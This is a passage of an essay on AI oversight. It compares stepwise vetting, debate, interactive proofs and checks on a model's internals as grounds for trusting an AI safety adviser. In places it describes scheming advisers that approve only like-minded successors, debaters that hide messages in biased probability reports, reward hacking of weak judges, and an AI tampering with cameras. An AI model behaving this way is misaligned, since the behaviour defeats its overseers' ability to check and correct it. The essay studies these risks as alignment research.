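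Keeping each AI only slightly better than its grader lets the grader follow most of the work, but it also makes the grading harder. An examiner can easily tell a first-year essay from a professor's article, but she may be close to guessing when she compares articles by two professors. The grader likewise has to detect a slight difference in work that is partly beyond it. There may be a gap small enough for the grader to follow the work and large enough for it to detect the difference, but nobody has shown that there is one for philosophy.

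Grading AIs for competence also gives them a reason to display the signs of competence. An AI trained to earn high marks might learn to raise only objections it can answer, and to write in the measured tone that philosophers associate with good judgement. Levy's point about well-prepared debaters applies here. The problem could get worse along the chain if each AI looks for the habits that earned it high marks. A philosophical tradition can reward the wrong habits for a very long time, unlike mathematics, where a false theorem would eventually cause trouble.

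The chain also shares a difficulty with Shulman's plan, because even perfectly accurate grading for skill might leave faulty starting intuitions in place.

### How errors add up

Suppose that each step preserves trustworthiness with probability 0.95, given that all the earlier steps did. The probability that it survives ten steps is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So a method of vetting that works 19 times out of 20 leaves a 40% chance that the last adviser is untrustworthy. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the result is much better:

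0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

Ten steps would take the simulated researcher from three months to 256 years, so these are not unreasonably long chains.

The case for taking smaller steps depends on the risk falling faster than the size of the step. Suppose that one large jump would fail half the time. If developers divide it into ten steps, each with a tenth of the risk, then each step fails 5% of the time and the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time, which is only a little better than the single jump. Dividing it into a thousand steps would raise that only to about 61%. But if a step one-tenth the size has a hundredth of the risk, each of the ten steps fails 0.5% of the time and the chain succeeds about 95% of the time.

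The figure of 0.99 is also harder to achieve than it looks, because it is the share of approved systems that are trustworthy, not the accuracy of the vetting. Consider an adviser that approves 99% of trustworthy candidates and 1% of untrustworthy ones. If half of the candidates are trustworthy, 99% of those it approves will be. But if only one in ten is trustworthy, then out of 1,000 candidates it will approve 99 of the 100 trustworthy ones and 9 of the 900 untrustworthy ones, so about 8% of the approved candidates will be untrustworthy. Developers who keep producing candidates until one passes could easily have such a low share of trustworthy candidates, especially if trustworthy systems become harder to build as capability increases.

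Developers also could not easily measure how often a vetting step fails. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 300 steps without a failure to be confident that fewer than 1% fail. They could run trials on weak systems whose trustworthiness people can establish independently, and weak-to-strong experiments already test something like a single step. But to apply the results to the strongest systems, they would have to assume that vetting works as well on those as on weak ones.

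Supporters reply, with good reason, that the multiplication treats every error as permanent. They compare a trustworthy system to a ball resting at the bottom of a bowl. A small distribution shift pushes the ball up the side, but it rolls back as the systems find and repair the damage. Only a large shift would push it over the rim. If the steps are small and the systems have time to correct themselves after each one, the errors need not accumulate.

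A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Keep the 5% chance that a trustworthy system produces an untrustworthy successor, but suppose that there is also a 50% chance at each step that somebody notices an existing fault and repairs it. If *p* is the probability that the current system is trustworthy, it settles where losses and repairs balance:

0.05 × *p* = 0.5 × (1 − *p*)

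This gives *p* ≈ 0.91 whether the chain has ten steps or a hundred. Without repairs, the chance would be less than 1% after a hundred steps.

The reply therefore depends on which system would do the repairing. A system with bad judgement may use that same judgement to examine itself. Supporters suggest running a variety of systems at every stage, so that they make different mistakes and can notice one another's. If they were all copies of one system, a persuasive but mistaken idea could spread through all of them unchallenged. Kim and colleagues found that the mistakes of more accurate models coincide more often, which suggests that such variety will take effort to achieve.

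Some faults may also be beyond repair. An adviser that hides its aims could approve only successors that share them, and those successors would not correct the fault. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing such a fault, the chance of avoiding it is about 90% over ten steps and 61% over fifty, however well the systems repair ordinary mistakes. The ball-in-a-bowl picture is most convincing for mistakes that a well-meaning system would correct.

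### Successors that improve on their makers

Redwood Research calls its more developed version of the same hope the "Basin of Good Deference". AIs are in this basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so while avoiding catastrophes. The first AIs would not need to be perfect, since later ones would remove many of their faults. But they would need to remain corrigible, meaning open to correction by some group of people, and to pass that trait on. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works and how hard it would be to enter.

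The plan is meant to make the first step easier in several ways. Developers would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, and no more capable than top human experts, because such AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Even these AIs might work more than 30 times as fast as people, which would let them do two and a half years of human work in a month. The handover could also be partial. If the AIs were good at research but bad at strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later generation of AIs could take over.

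Redwood Research tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that such AIs would manage the risks, given a good start and a small to moderate amount of time, such as a month's lead over the dangers they must handle. This estimate covers the whole process, so if there were ten steps and no way to repair a failed step, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time. The post mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests misleading, so the estimate excludes that work, which may be the hardest part.

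AIs that take the time to repair every fault may fall behind less careful rivals. Redwood Research describes the extra effort needed to keep successors trustworthy as a tax on the effort needed to make them more capable. The extra effort could be negligible, or it could be ten times the effort spent on capability. AIs might gain time, for example by persuading governments to slow everyone down. But they might not know how much time they needed, since improving a successor's judgement could be easier than telling whether it had improved enough.

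Everything depends on making the next handover go well, which even an entirely sincere AI could do badly and which people cannot effectively check. Redwood Research describes this task as open-ended and full of conceptual difficulties, with poor feedback on whether anyone is doing it well.

### Garbage in, garbage out

Critics of stepwise vetting ask how it avoids the problem programmers call "garbage in, garbage out", where bad data produces bad results. If people cannot tell good safety research from bad, they will sometimes reward bad research, and an AI trained on their rewards will learn to produce whatever those people like.

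Suppose a foundation's staff believe that human-level AI is decades away. They want an AI that would tell them if they believed this only out of social conformity, but they can train it only on their own writings and judgements. They hold a contest for the best essay criticising their views, and their judges give the prize to one arguing that they worry too much. An AI trained to please these judges would be unlikely to learn to tell the staff that they were complacent.

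The critics accept that developers can often train an AI to solve a problem when they can tell whether it has been solved. When they cannot tell, the training rewards the AI for finding flaws in their judgement. The critics want supporters to name the simple principle that gets around this, and suspect that a complicated plan with many stages hides the lack of one. Similarly, the inventor of a perpetual motion machine with enough wheels and weights may lose track of where the energy is supposed to come from.

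Making each step small does not guarantee that the final system can be trusted. A foundation could build a chain of ten AIs, each vetted by the one before, and all ten might share the belief that human-level AI is decades away. Each step of the induction could work perfectly and the conclusion would still fail, because the first system was not trustworthy on this question. A chain can preserve the trustworthiness it starts with, but any improvement has to come from another source.

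Supporters look for that source in how people revise their opinions. They agree that an AI trained to repeat the views of today's safety researchers would be much worse than researchers who had far more time to think. They propose training it to change its mind as the most reasonable researchers would in response to new evidence and arguments. If it starts from their present views and then does the equivalent of many years of good research, it could reach conclusions that none of them holds now or could have marked as correct. The researchers would have to judge whether it was reasoning well, which they might be able to do even without knowing the answers.

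Developers could test this by removing all 2024 and 2025 safety research from an AI's training data and asking it to make progress from there. If it rediscovered many of the same results much faster than people had, that would be some evidence of its ability to do long projects. Developers could also give it the evidence from those years a little at a time and see whether it changed its mind at sensible moments. Both tests are better than the essay contest because they compare the AI with something other than the judges' current preferences. They would be expensive, though, so developers could run only a few.

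The proposal helps the foundation only if its staff judge reasoning better than they judge conclusions, and they may not. If an AI moved towards a much earlier date after reading some new results, staff who were sure of the later date might attribute the change to bad reasoning. Past cases would give them a better standard, because by now they might admit that they had once ignored a warning for too long. But past cases can only correct the kinds of mistake that people eventually noticed. If the staff share a blind spot that nothing has exposed, the tests won't cover it either, and Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes of this kind are the main danger.

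Supporters can reply that they claim only that the AI's conclusions would be about as good as those people would reach with much more time, not that the method would correct every human blind spot. This narrower claim is easier to defend. It would justify trusting the adviser on a question the team could have settled in fifty years, but it gives less reason to trust it on a question people would keep getting wrong.

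Some researchers who are otherwise sympathetic to the plan add that the AI has to make a real effort. Even without a hidden objective, it could reason well when tested on short problems but produce work that merely looks finished on a long and confusing project. Developers can test for this on long tasks with known outcomes, but they most want to hand over tasks whose outcomes they don't know.

### Work that cannot be split

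A more practical objection to the simulated researchers is that ten people who each spend three months on a problem may not get as far as one person who spends 30 months on it. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems are inherently serial, because each step of the computation depends on earlier ones and extra processors cannot efficiently shorten the sequence. They find such problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulations and sequential decision-making. (Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that some problems in P are like this.) If safety research is also inherently serial, a group of three-month simulations may be unable to do what a single six-month simulation could.

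The copies could instead work one after another, each starting from the previous copy's notes. But notes leave things out, such as a half-formed suspicion about an odd result, and each new copy needs time to read them. A ten-year project would take 40 three-month shifts. If the notes became so long that reading them took three months, later copies would have no time to add anything.

Supporters do not need a relay of that length, since each step only has to cover a doubling, from three months to six or from six to twelve. The copies also may not have to reproduce the stronger simulation's work to judge it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. So the objection does not rule out stepwise vetting, but it does undermine the assumption that 30 months of labour in ten separate pieces must be enough to vet six months of continuous thought.

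Developers could try dividing the work more finely. In the extreme case, each copy would act as a single logic gate, a basic component of computer circuits, and enough copies together could carry out any computation. But the copies being trustworthy would no longer be a reason to trust the result, because a dangerous program also runs on harmless gates. The more finely developers divide the work, the less they can infer about the whole from the soundness of each piece.

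A more realistic proposal is to have AIs write up their research as separate claims, each with its own evidence and stated assumptions. The safety team could read the top-level argument and trace the assumptions it doubted to the experiments behind them. It could also ask whether the AIs had considered a particular objection and have them show where in their logs they did. If the AIs could do this repeatedly, the team might reasonably start to think that its own further work would add little.

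This would be a great improvement on thousands of unstructured pages, but it works only if the important mistakes lie within single claims. Suppose ten reviewers each approve one chapter of the safety report. In chapter 2, a model that politely changes the subject counts as having refused a dangerous request, while in chapter 9 it does not. Each chapter may be correct by its own definition, but adding their figures together may still be a mistake. Somebody has to understand how the chapters fit together, which the team could not do.

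Supporters treat the chain of simulated researchers mainly as an illustration, conceding that it would probably be an inefficient way to build better systems. They expect developers to train each new system largely on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, then train it a little more on work that is harder to check. Later systems would build their successors the same way until they found a better method. This version avoids the need to cut long projects into short pieces, but it assumes that skill and good conduct carry over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. People who rely on track records have to make the same assumption.

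### Whether people would do better

Some supporters of the handover argue that letting sufficiently capable and trustworthy AIs do the work would be no riskier than keeping people in charge of it. People leak secrets, make mistakes, and stop paying attention after too many false alarms. Their oversight may also become a formality. If AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, and checking a task takes as long as doing it, a company would need 5,000 people checking for eight hours a day to keep up. A smaller staff might keep approving the work with little idea of what was in it.

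By this standard, compounding errors matter less, because human oversight might deteriorate just as quickly. If a chain of AIs has a 60% chance of ending in a trustworthy adviser, and the team's own review has only a 50% chance of being right, the team may do better to use the chain.

But the team can have a good reason to follow its adviser without having a good reason to believe it. Someone lost in the mountains may sensibly take the more promising of two paths and still think that it probably leads nowhere. Likewise, if the team deferred to its adviser only because its own judgement was worse, it could not honestly write in a safety case that the new model was unlikely to do serious harm. It might also be able to delay the release. Redwood Research expects that developers in a great hurry may have nothing better than deference, but it considers deference hugely risky in those circumstances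 and would much rather they found more time.

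## The view that an answer can be checked by someone who could not have found it

In stepwise vetting, the safety team still has to believe its last adviser on the basis of other AIs' approval. Supporters of debate and related methods hope that the team will not need to trust the adviser at all. If the adviser supplies something the team can check for itself, such as a proof, the team has a reason to believe the answer even if the adviser is dishonest.

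### Finding and checking

This hope depends on some answers being much easier to check than to find. Take three statements, *a*, *b* and *c*, each of which may be true or false, and combine them in a formula:

(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*) and (*a* or not *b*)

The three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, and only one makes the whole formula true: *a* true, *b* false and *c* true. Someone who has this answer can check it by finding one true item in each bracket. With 100 statements there are 2^100 combinations, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Real programs use much better methods than trying every combination, but no known method is fast on every formula. A person could still check a proposed combination against 400 brackets in about an hour.

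However, this check works only when the adviser says that some combination makes the formula true, because it can then show the combination. If it says that no combination does, it generally has nothing as short to show, and the team must trust it again. The team's own question has the same difficulty, since a single example can prove that a model does serious harm in some circumstances, but no list of harmless examples can prove that it never will.

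### Questioning a stronger prover

In the 1980s, complexity theorists got around this problem by letting the checker ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has at most a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. If the friend is telling the truth, he can always say whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he has to guess, and he would be right in all 20 of 20 rounds only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, she has a very good reason to believe him, although she still can't see the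 difference.

A verifier can also test the claim that no combination makes a formula true. She writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every combination that works and 0 for every other. The sum of its values over all 2^100 combinations is the number of combinations that work, which the prover claims is 0. The verifier cannot add up so many values, so she asks the prover to sum over every variable except the first and send her the resulting polynomial in the first variable. She checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.

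If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass this check. But two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at most at *d* points, so if the verifier picks a number at random from a very large range, the false polynomial will almost certainly have the wrong value there. The prover then has to defend that wrong value in the same way for the second variable, then the third, and so on. After the last variable, the verifier can calculate the original polynomial's value herself and see that the prover's value is wrong.

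In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. Unlike a track record, the guarantee from an interactive proof also covers deliberate deception, because a dishonest adviser cannot prepare for questions that the verifier picks at random as she goes along.

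But the verifier needs a question she can turn into exact arithmetic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the more ordinary situation where a person questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer. This resembles *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks it questions. In earlier experiments with human consultants, the consultants caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. A prover can obscure evidence much more easily in English than in algebra.

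### Debate

Irving and colleagues add a second AI to find the first one's mistakes. Both AIs answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each is rewarded for exposing the other's errors. They choose their own answers and may even give the same one.

For example, suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge only has to settle the point about passports, not compare everything that could be said about the two places. If both debaters always choose their strongest argument, the outcome of this one line of argument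 is evidence about all the others. Similarly, a novice who cannot judge a single move by AlphaZero can let two copies of it play to the end and count the score. This reasoning assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

A counting problem shows why the judge can get by with so little work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to 169. There are 95 primes below 500 and 73 above it, so at least one of her counts must be too high. If she says 95 and 74, Bob points to the upper half, and she has to split that too. After at most ten splits they reach a single number, perhaps 871, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that it is 13 × 67, and Bob wins. If Alice had given the true counts, Bob would have had no false one to point to. Doubling the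 range adds only one more split, so a judge could settle a count up to 2^100 by checking about 100 additions and testing whether one number is prime.

With enough rounds, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE. Write *H* for the judge's rule, *q* for the question, and *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on for the debaters' statements. Alice can win if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

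This means that she can open with a statement that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, at every turn, until *H* rules in her favour. The proof assumes that *H* is a polynomial-time algorithm, chosen to suit the problem, that never misjudges the final point. It also assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe the result only as an analogy. They leave it to experiments to show whether people are good enough judges, since a person might, for instance, keep believing a false opening statement that fits what they already think.

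Interactive proofs already reach PSPACE with one prover, so in theory a second debater does not extend what a judge can settle. Debate is attractive because the judge does not have to turn the question into polynomials, so she may be able to judge an argument in plain language.

The safety team could have one copy of its adviser argue that the experiments show the new model is safe, and another argue that they do not. The second copy might point to the test file named "scheming_test.py", which anyone on the team could open. But the verdict depends on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, and a debater could discredit one without changing what the rest show. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that a rival could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it. They admit that people often find probabilistic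 arguments hard to judge.

### Errors that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem when they tried debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose *x* is the product of two enormous primes. A computer can quickly establish that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten statements is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he challenges one at random, he has a nine in ten chance of picking a true statement and losing the debate.

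One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, but this gives up the main advantage of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 preprint) instead changes Bob's task. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, including how they depend on one another. Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and that smaller claim becomes the subject of the next round. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to settle directly. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses points if she gets it wrong.

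In the example, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one of the ten contains one. His estimates already imply that *x* is not prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably choose a range without one, where his 90% is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten more, his next estimates can be wrong by about one point. She has hidden the error so well that she cannot use it against Bob. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can avoid losing to a dishonest Alice with not much more computing than she uses, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts. Their bound on his extra work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

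An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn this, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could defeat the argument.

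Alice also has to know the answers to the smaller claims, and she needs only one stable argument. If every argument she has is unstable, she will lose even if her conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. A safety team that used it would therefore sometimes have to reject a safe model. Even for stable arguments, the reward that the theorem guarantees an honest Alice shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. It is 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for *d* levels of division, or 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and there are five levels. (The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed it.)

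### Learning to debate

These theorems show that honest debaters have a winning strategy, but an AI would still have to learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to work out the judge's rule from her verdicts. It constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn to give the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. This result is awkward because competition is supposed to make debate trustworthy, though it does not show how common such cases are.

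Lechner and colleagues also find that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. They construct problems that a learner could master after *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but on which *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 200 wrong answers. By contrast, some methods of learning from ordinary labels eventually reach an error rate close to the share of labels that are wrong. These are again worst cases, but they make it harder to assume that a judge who is nearly always right will produce debaters who are nearly always right.

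A debater can also mislead the judge while saying only true things and helping her reach the right verdict. It usually has several ways to win and can choose among them to serve another aim. For example, if the safety team's adviser had twenty sound arguments that a model was safe, it could use only those that also made a rival company look careless.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in a mathematical model of debate where the debater must report probabilities with reasonable accuracy. A debater that should report 50% might always report slightly more, or always slightly less, to convey something unrelated to the question. Each report is close enough to pass, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking several rounds together to detect a persistent bias, but this gives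 the judge more work and limits only the strategy studied. The team could therefore be justified in believing the verdict and still form a false impression of something else.

### Debates with real judges

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole image, but the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels that they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge correctly identified 59.4% of the images when the six pixels were random and 88.9% after a debate. Its accuracy after a debate fell to 74.4% when the program arguing for a wrong digit did not have to name that digit in advance.

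In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models debate questions about a passage that the models could read and the judge could not. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges got 60% of the questions right without help and 88% after reading a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 75.6% with a debate, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when the researchers made a lone consultant more persuasive.

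These judges lacked information, however, and debaters could help just by quoting the passage, whereas the safety team has all the pages but cannot follow them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations with weaker models as judges. Debate was better than letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything. Debate was also better than consultancy on every task when the researchers picked the consultant's side at random.

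That last comparison favors debate more than it may seem to, because the consultant argued for a wrong answer about half the time. A person who consults a good model normally gets the model's best answer. Recchia and colleagues compared their methods of assisting human judges with this more natural kind of consultancy and found no overall advantage. In 2025 they knew of no published experiment in which people did better with any such method than by simply asking a modern frontier model.

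Later experiments with people do not quite fill this gap. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy about COVID-19 claims by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements about scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the change under consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not significant.

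The people in this experiment clearly learned something from the debates, but with two answers to choose from, their 57.6% accuracy is not far above guessing. The consultant also argued for the false answer half the time, so the challenge from Recchia and colleagues still stands. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could have been due to chance.

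Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used model judges to make the fairer comparison. A stronger model proposed solutions to coding and logic problems and defended them, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, and accepting a wrong solution is the error a safety team would most want to avoid.

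Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in that experiment. In the theory, though, the judge relies on long exchanges to narrow a dispute until she can settle it. The experiment therefore supports asking for a second opinion and checking it, but provides little evidence about questions that take many rounds to resolve.

Debate may be more useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it according to the true answers. The main gain was that accuracy did not drop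 again as training went on. This matters because developers who cannot measure accuracy would not know when to stop training.

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long criticisms, writing longer and longer ones and soon winning almost every debate. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, although this sometimes left it too little room to explain its points. They expect debate training to fail in this way unless designers restrict the debaters.

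### Proofs that a computer can check

This view has succeeded most clearly in mathematics, where a computer can replace the human judge. Lean is a programming language in which people or AIs can write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the stated axioms and definitions, regardless of the author's honesty, intelligence or track record. Readers still have to trust the part of Lean that checks proofs, but it is a small program that many people have examined, and it is the same for every proof.

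On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by a model that it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November. A mathematician who could not have found these Lean proofs can be confident that they are valid without reading them.

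Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers do not go below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgot this could give a valid proof of a formula that is false in ordinary arithmetic. Similarly, if a mistake in a definition means that no object satisfies it, a theorem about all such objects is true but worthless. A person has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question. The statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, but reading them takes expertise. Lean also does not establish that a result is new or important.

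The case for trusting the manuscripts without Lean proofs is much weaker. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, and the company revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative as saying that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

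Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is not an error rate because nobody has checked all the others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

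Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He could have accepted the result anyway if it had come with a Lean proof, but without one he has only the model's record to go on, much like the safety team.

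He could look at how often people found errors when they tried to translate the model's other proofs into Lean. But the 3/*n* rule would apply only if OpenAI had chosen those proofs at random, and it may have started with the easiest. Sutherland also wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which readers would need to judge the model's record properly.

### Questions without a short proof

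The safety team cannot ask its adviser for a Lean proof that the new model is safe, because nobody knows how to write "safe" in Lean. The adviser might prove that the model's output always has some exact property, such as never containing a certain string of characters. But to prove that the model will do no serious harm, someone would first have to define harm and describe the world in which the model will act. Most of the difficulty would lie in these definitions, which Lean does not check.

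Debate does not need such definitions, but Irving and colleagues point out that it needs evidence the debaters cannot fake. Two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. The team can settle a dispute about a test file by opening it, but it can't look up what the model will do after release.

There are also mathematical limits on what a trusted system can answer. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system cannot be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. An *accurate* system never gives a false answer, though it may say it does not know. People *trust* a system if they assume it is accurate. A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

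In the simplest version of the proof, people ask a system *A* whether computer programs will eventually stop. Someone writes a program *G* that queries *A* about *G* itself. *G* runs forever if *A* answers that *G* will stop, and stops at once if *A* gives any other answer. An accurate *A* therefore cannot answer that *G* will stop, because *G* would then run forever. So *A* gives another answer, and *G* stops. Anyone who trusts *A* to be accurate can follow this reasoning and prove that *G* stops, even though *A* cannot give that answer.

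The argument is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. But it does not show that people reason better than machines, as the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem. *G* is designed to defeat *A* specifically, and a different system might easily establish that *G* stops. People can also establish this only by assuming that *A* is accurate. *A* could itself prove that if *A* is accurate, *G* stops, and if the assumption is wrong, people's proof fails too.

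The main theorem rules out a system that people know is never wrong and that can also answer every question they can. It has little direct bearing on the team's adviser, which is wrong 5% of the time and so is not accurate in the theorem's sense. However, Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities. Neither result implies that a system must fail on the questions people want to ask.

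Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, about AI that must handle different wordings of the same question. They describe collections of arithmetic problems that some AI can always answer correctly if each problem has one fixed wording. Any AI that has to answer every equivalent wording will make infinitely many mistakes, so an AI that is never wrong must sometimes say "I don't know".

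They also prove that, for these problems, detecting the AI's mistakes is strictly harder than solving the problems. One reason is that a problem can have more than one right answer, so a checker who has a correct answer may still be unable to tell whether a different one is also correct. For the formula with 100 statements, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, but the team cannot assume the same of every question it might ask its adviser.

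## The view that trust needs evidence from inside the system

Track records, stepwise vetting and debate mostly judge an AI adviser by what it writes. Supporters of a fourth view think that what it writes can never be enough evidence, however good it is. Suppose the safety team's adviser could be one that reports what it believes or one that works out what the team would accept and says that. Both kinds would do equally well on the 500 old studies, because there the answer the team would accept is the right one. As with a scheming adviser, more checkable questions would not tell them apart, since they differ only where the team could be fooled. To find out which kind it has, the team needs to know how the adviser arrives at its answers.

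This way of talking assumes that a model has beliefs, which philosophers dispute. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's belief as whatever it consistently says when acting as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, much as the MASK testers do.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the diamond on camera but cannot follow the AI's plans. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show under each plan, and the AI chooses plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those plans might involve tampering with the camera so that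 it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering. The AI therefore already contains the information the owner needs, and the problem is to extract it.

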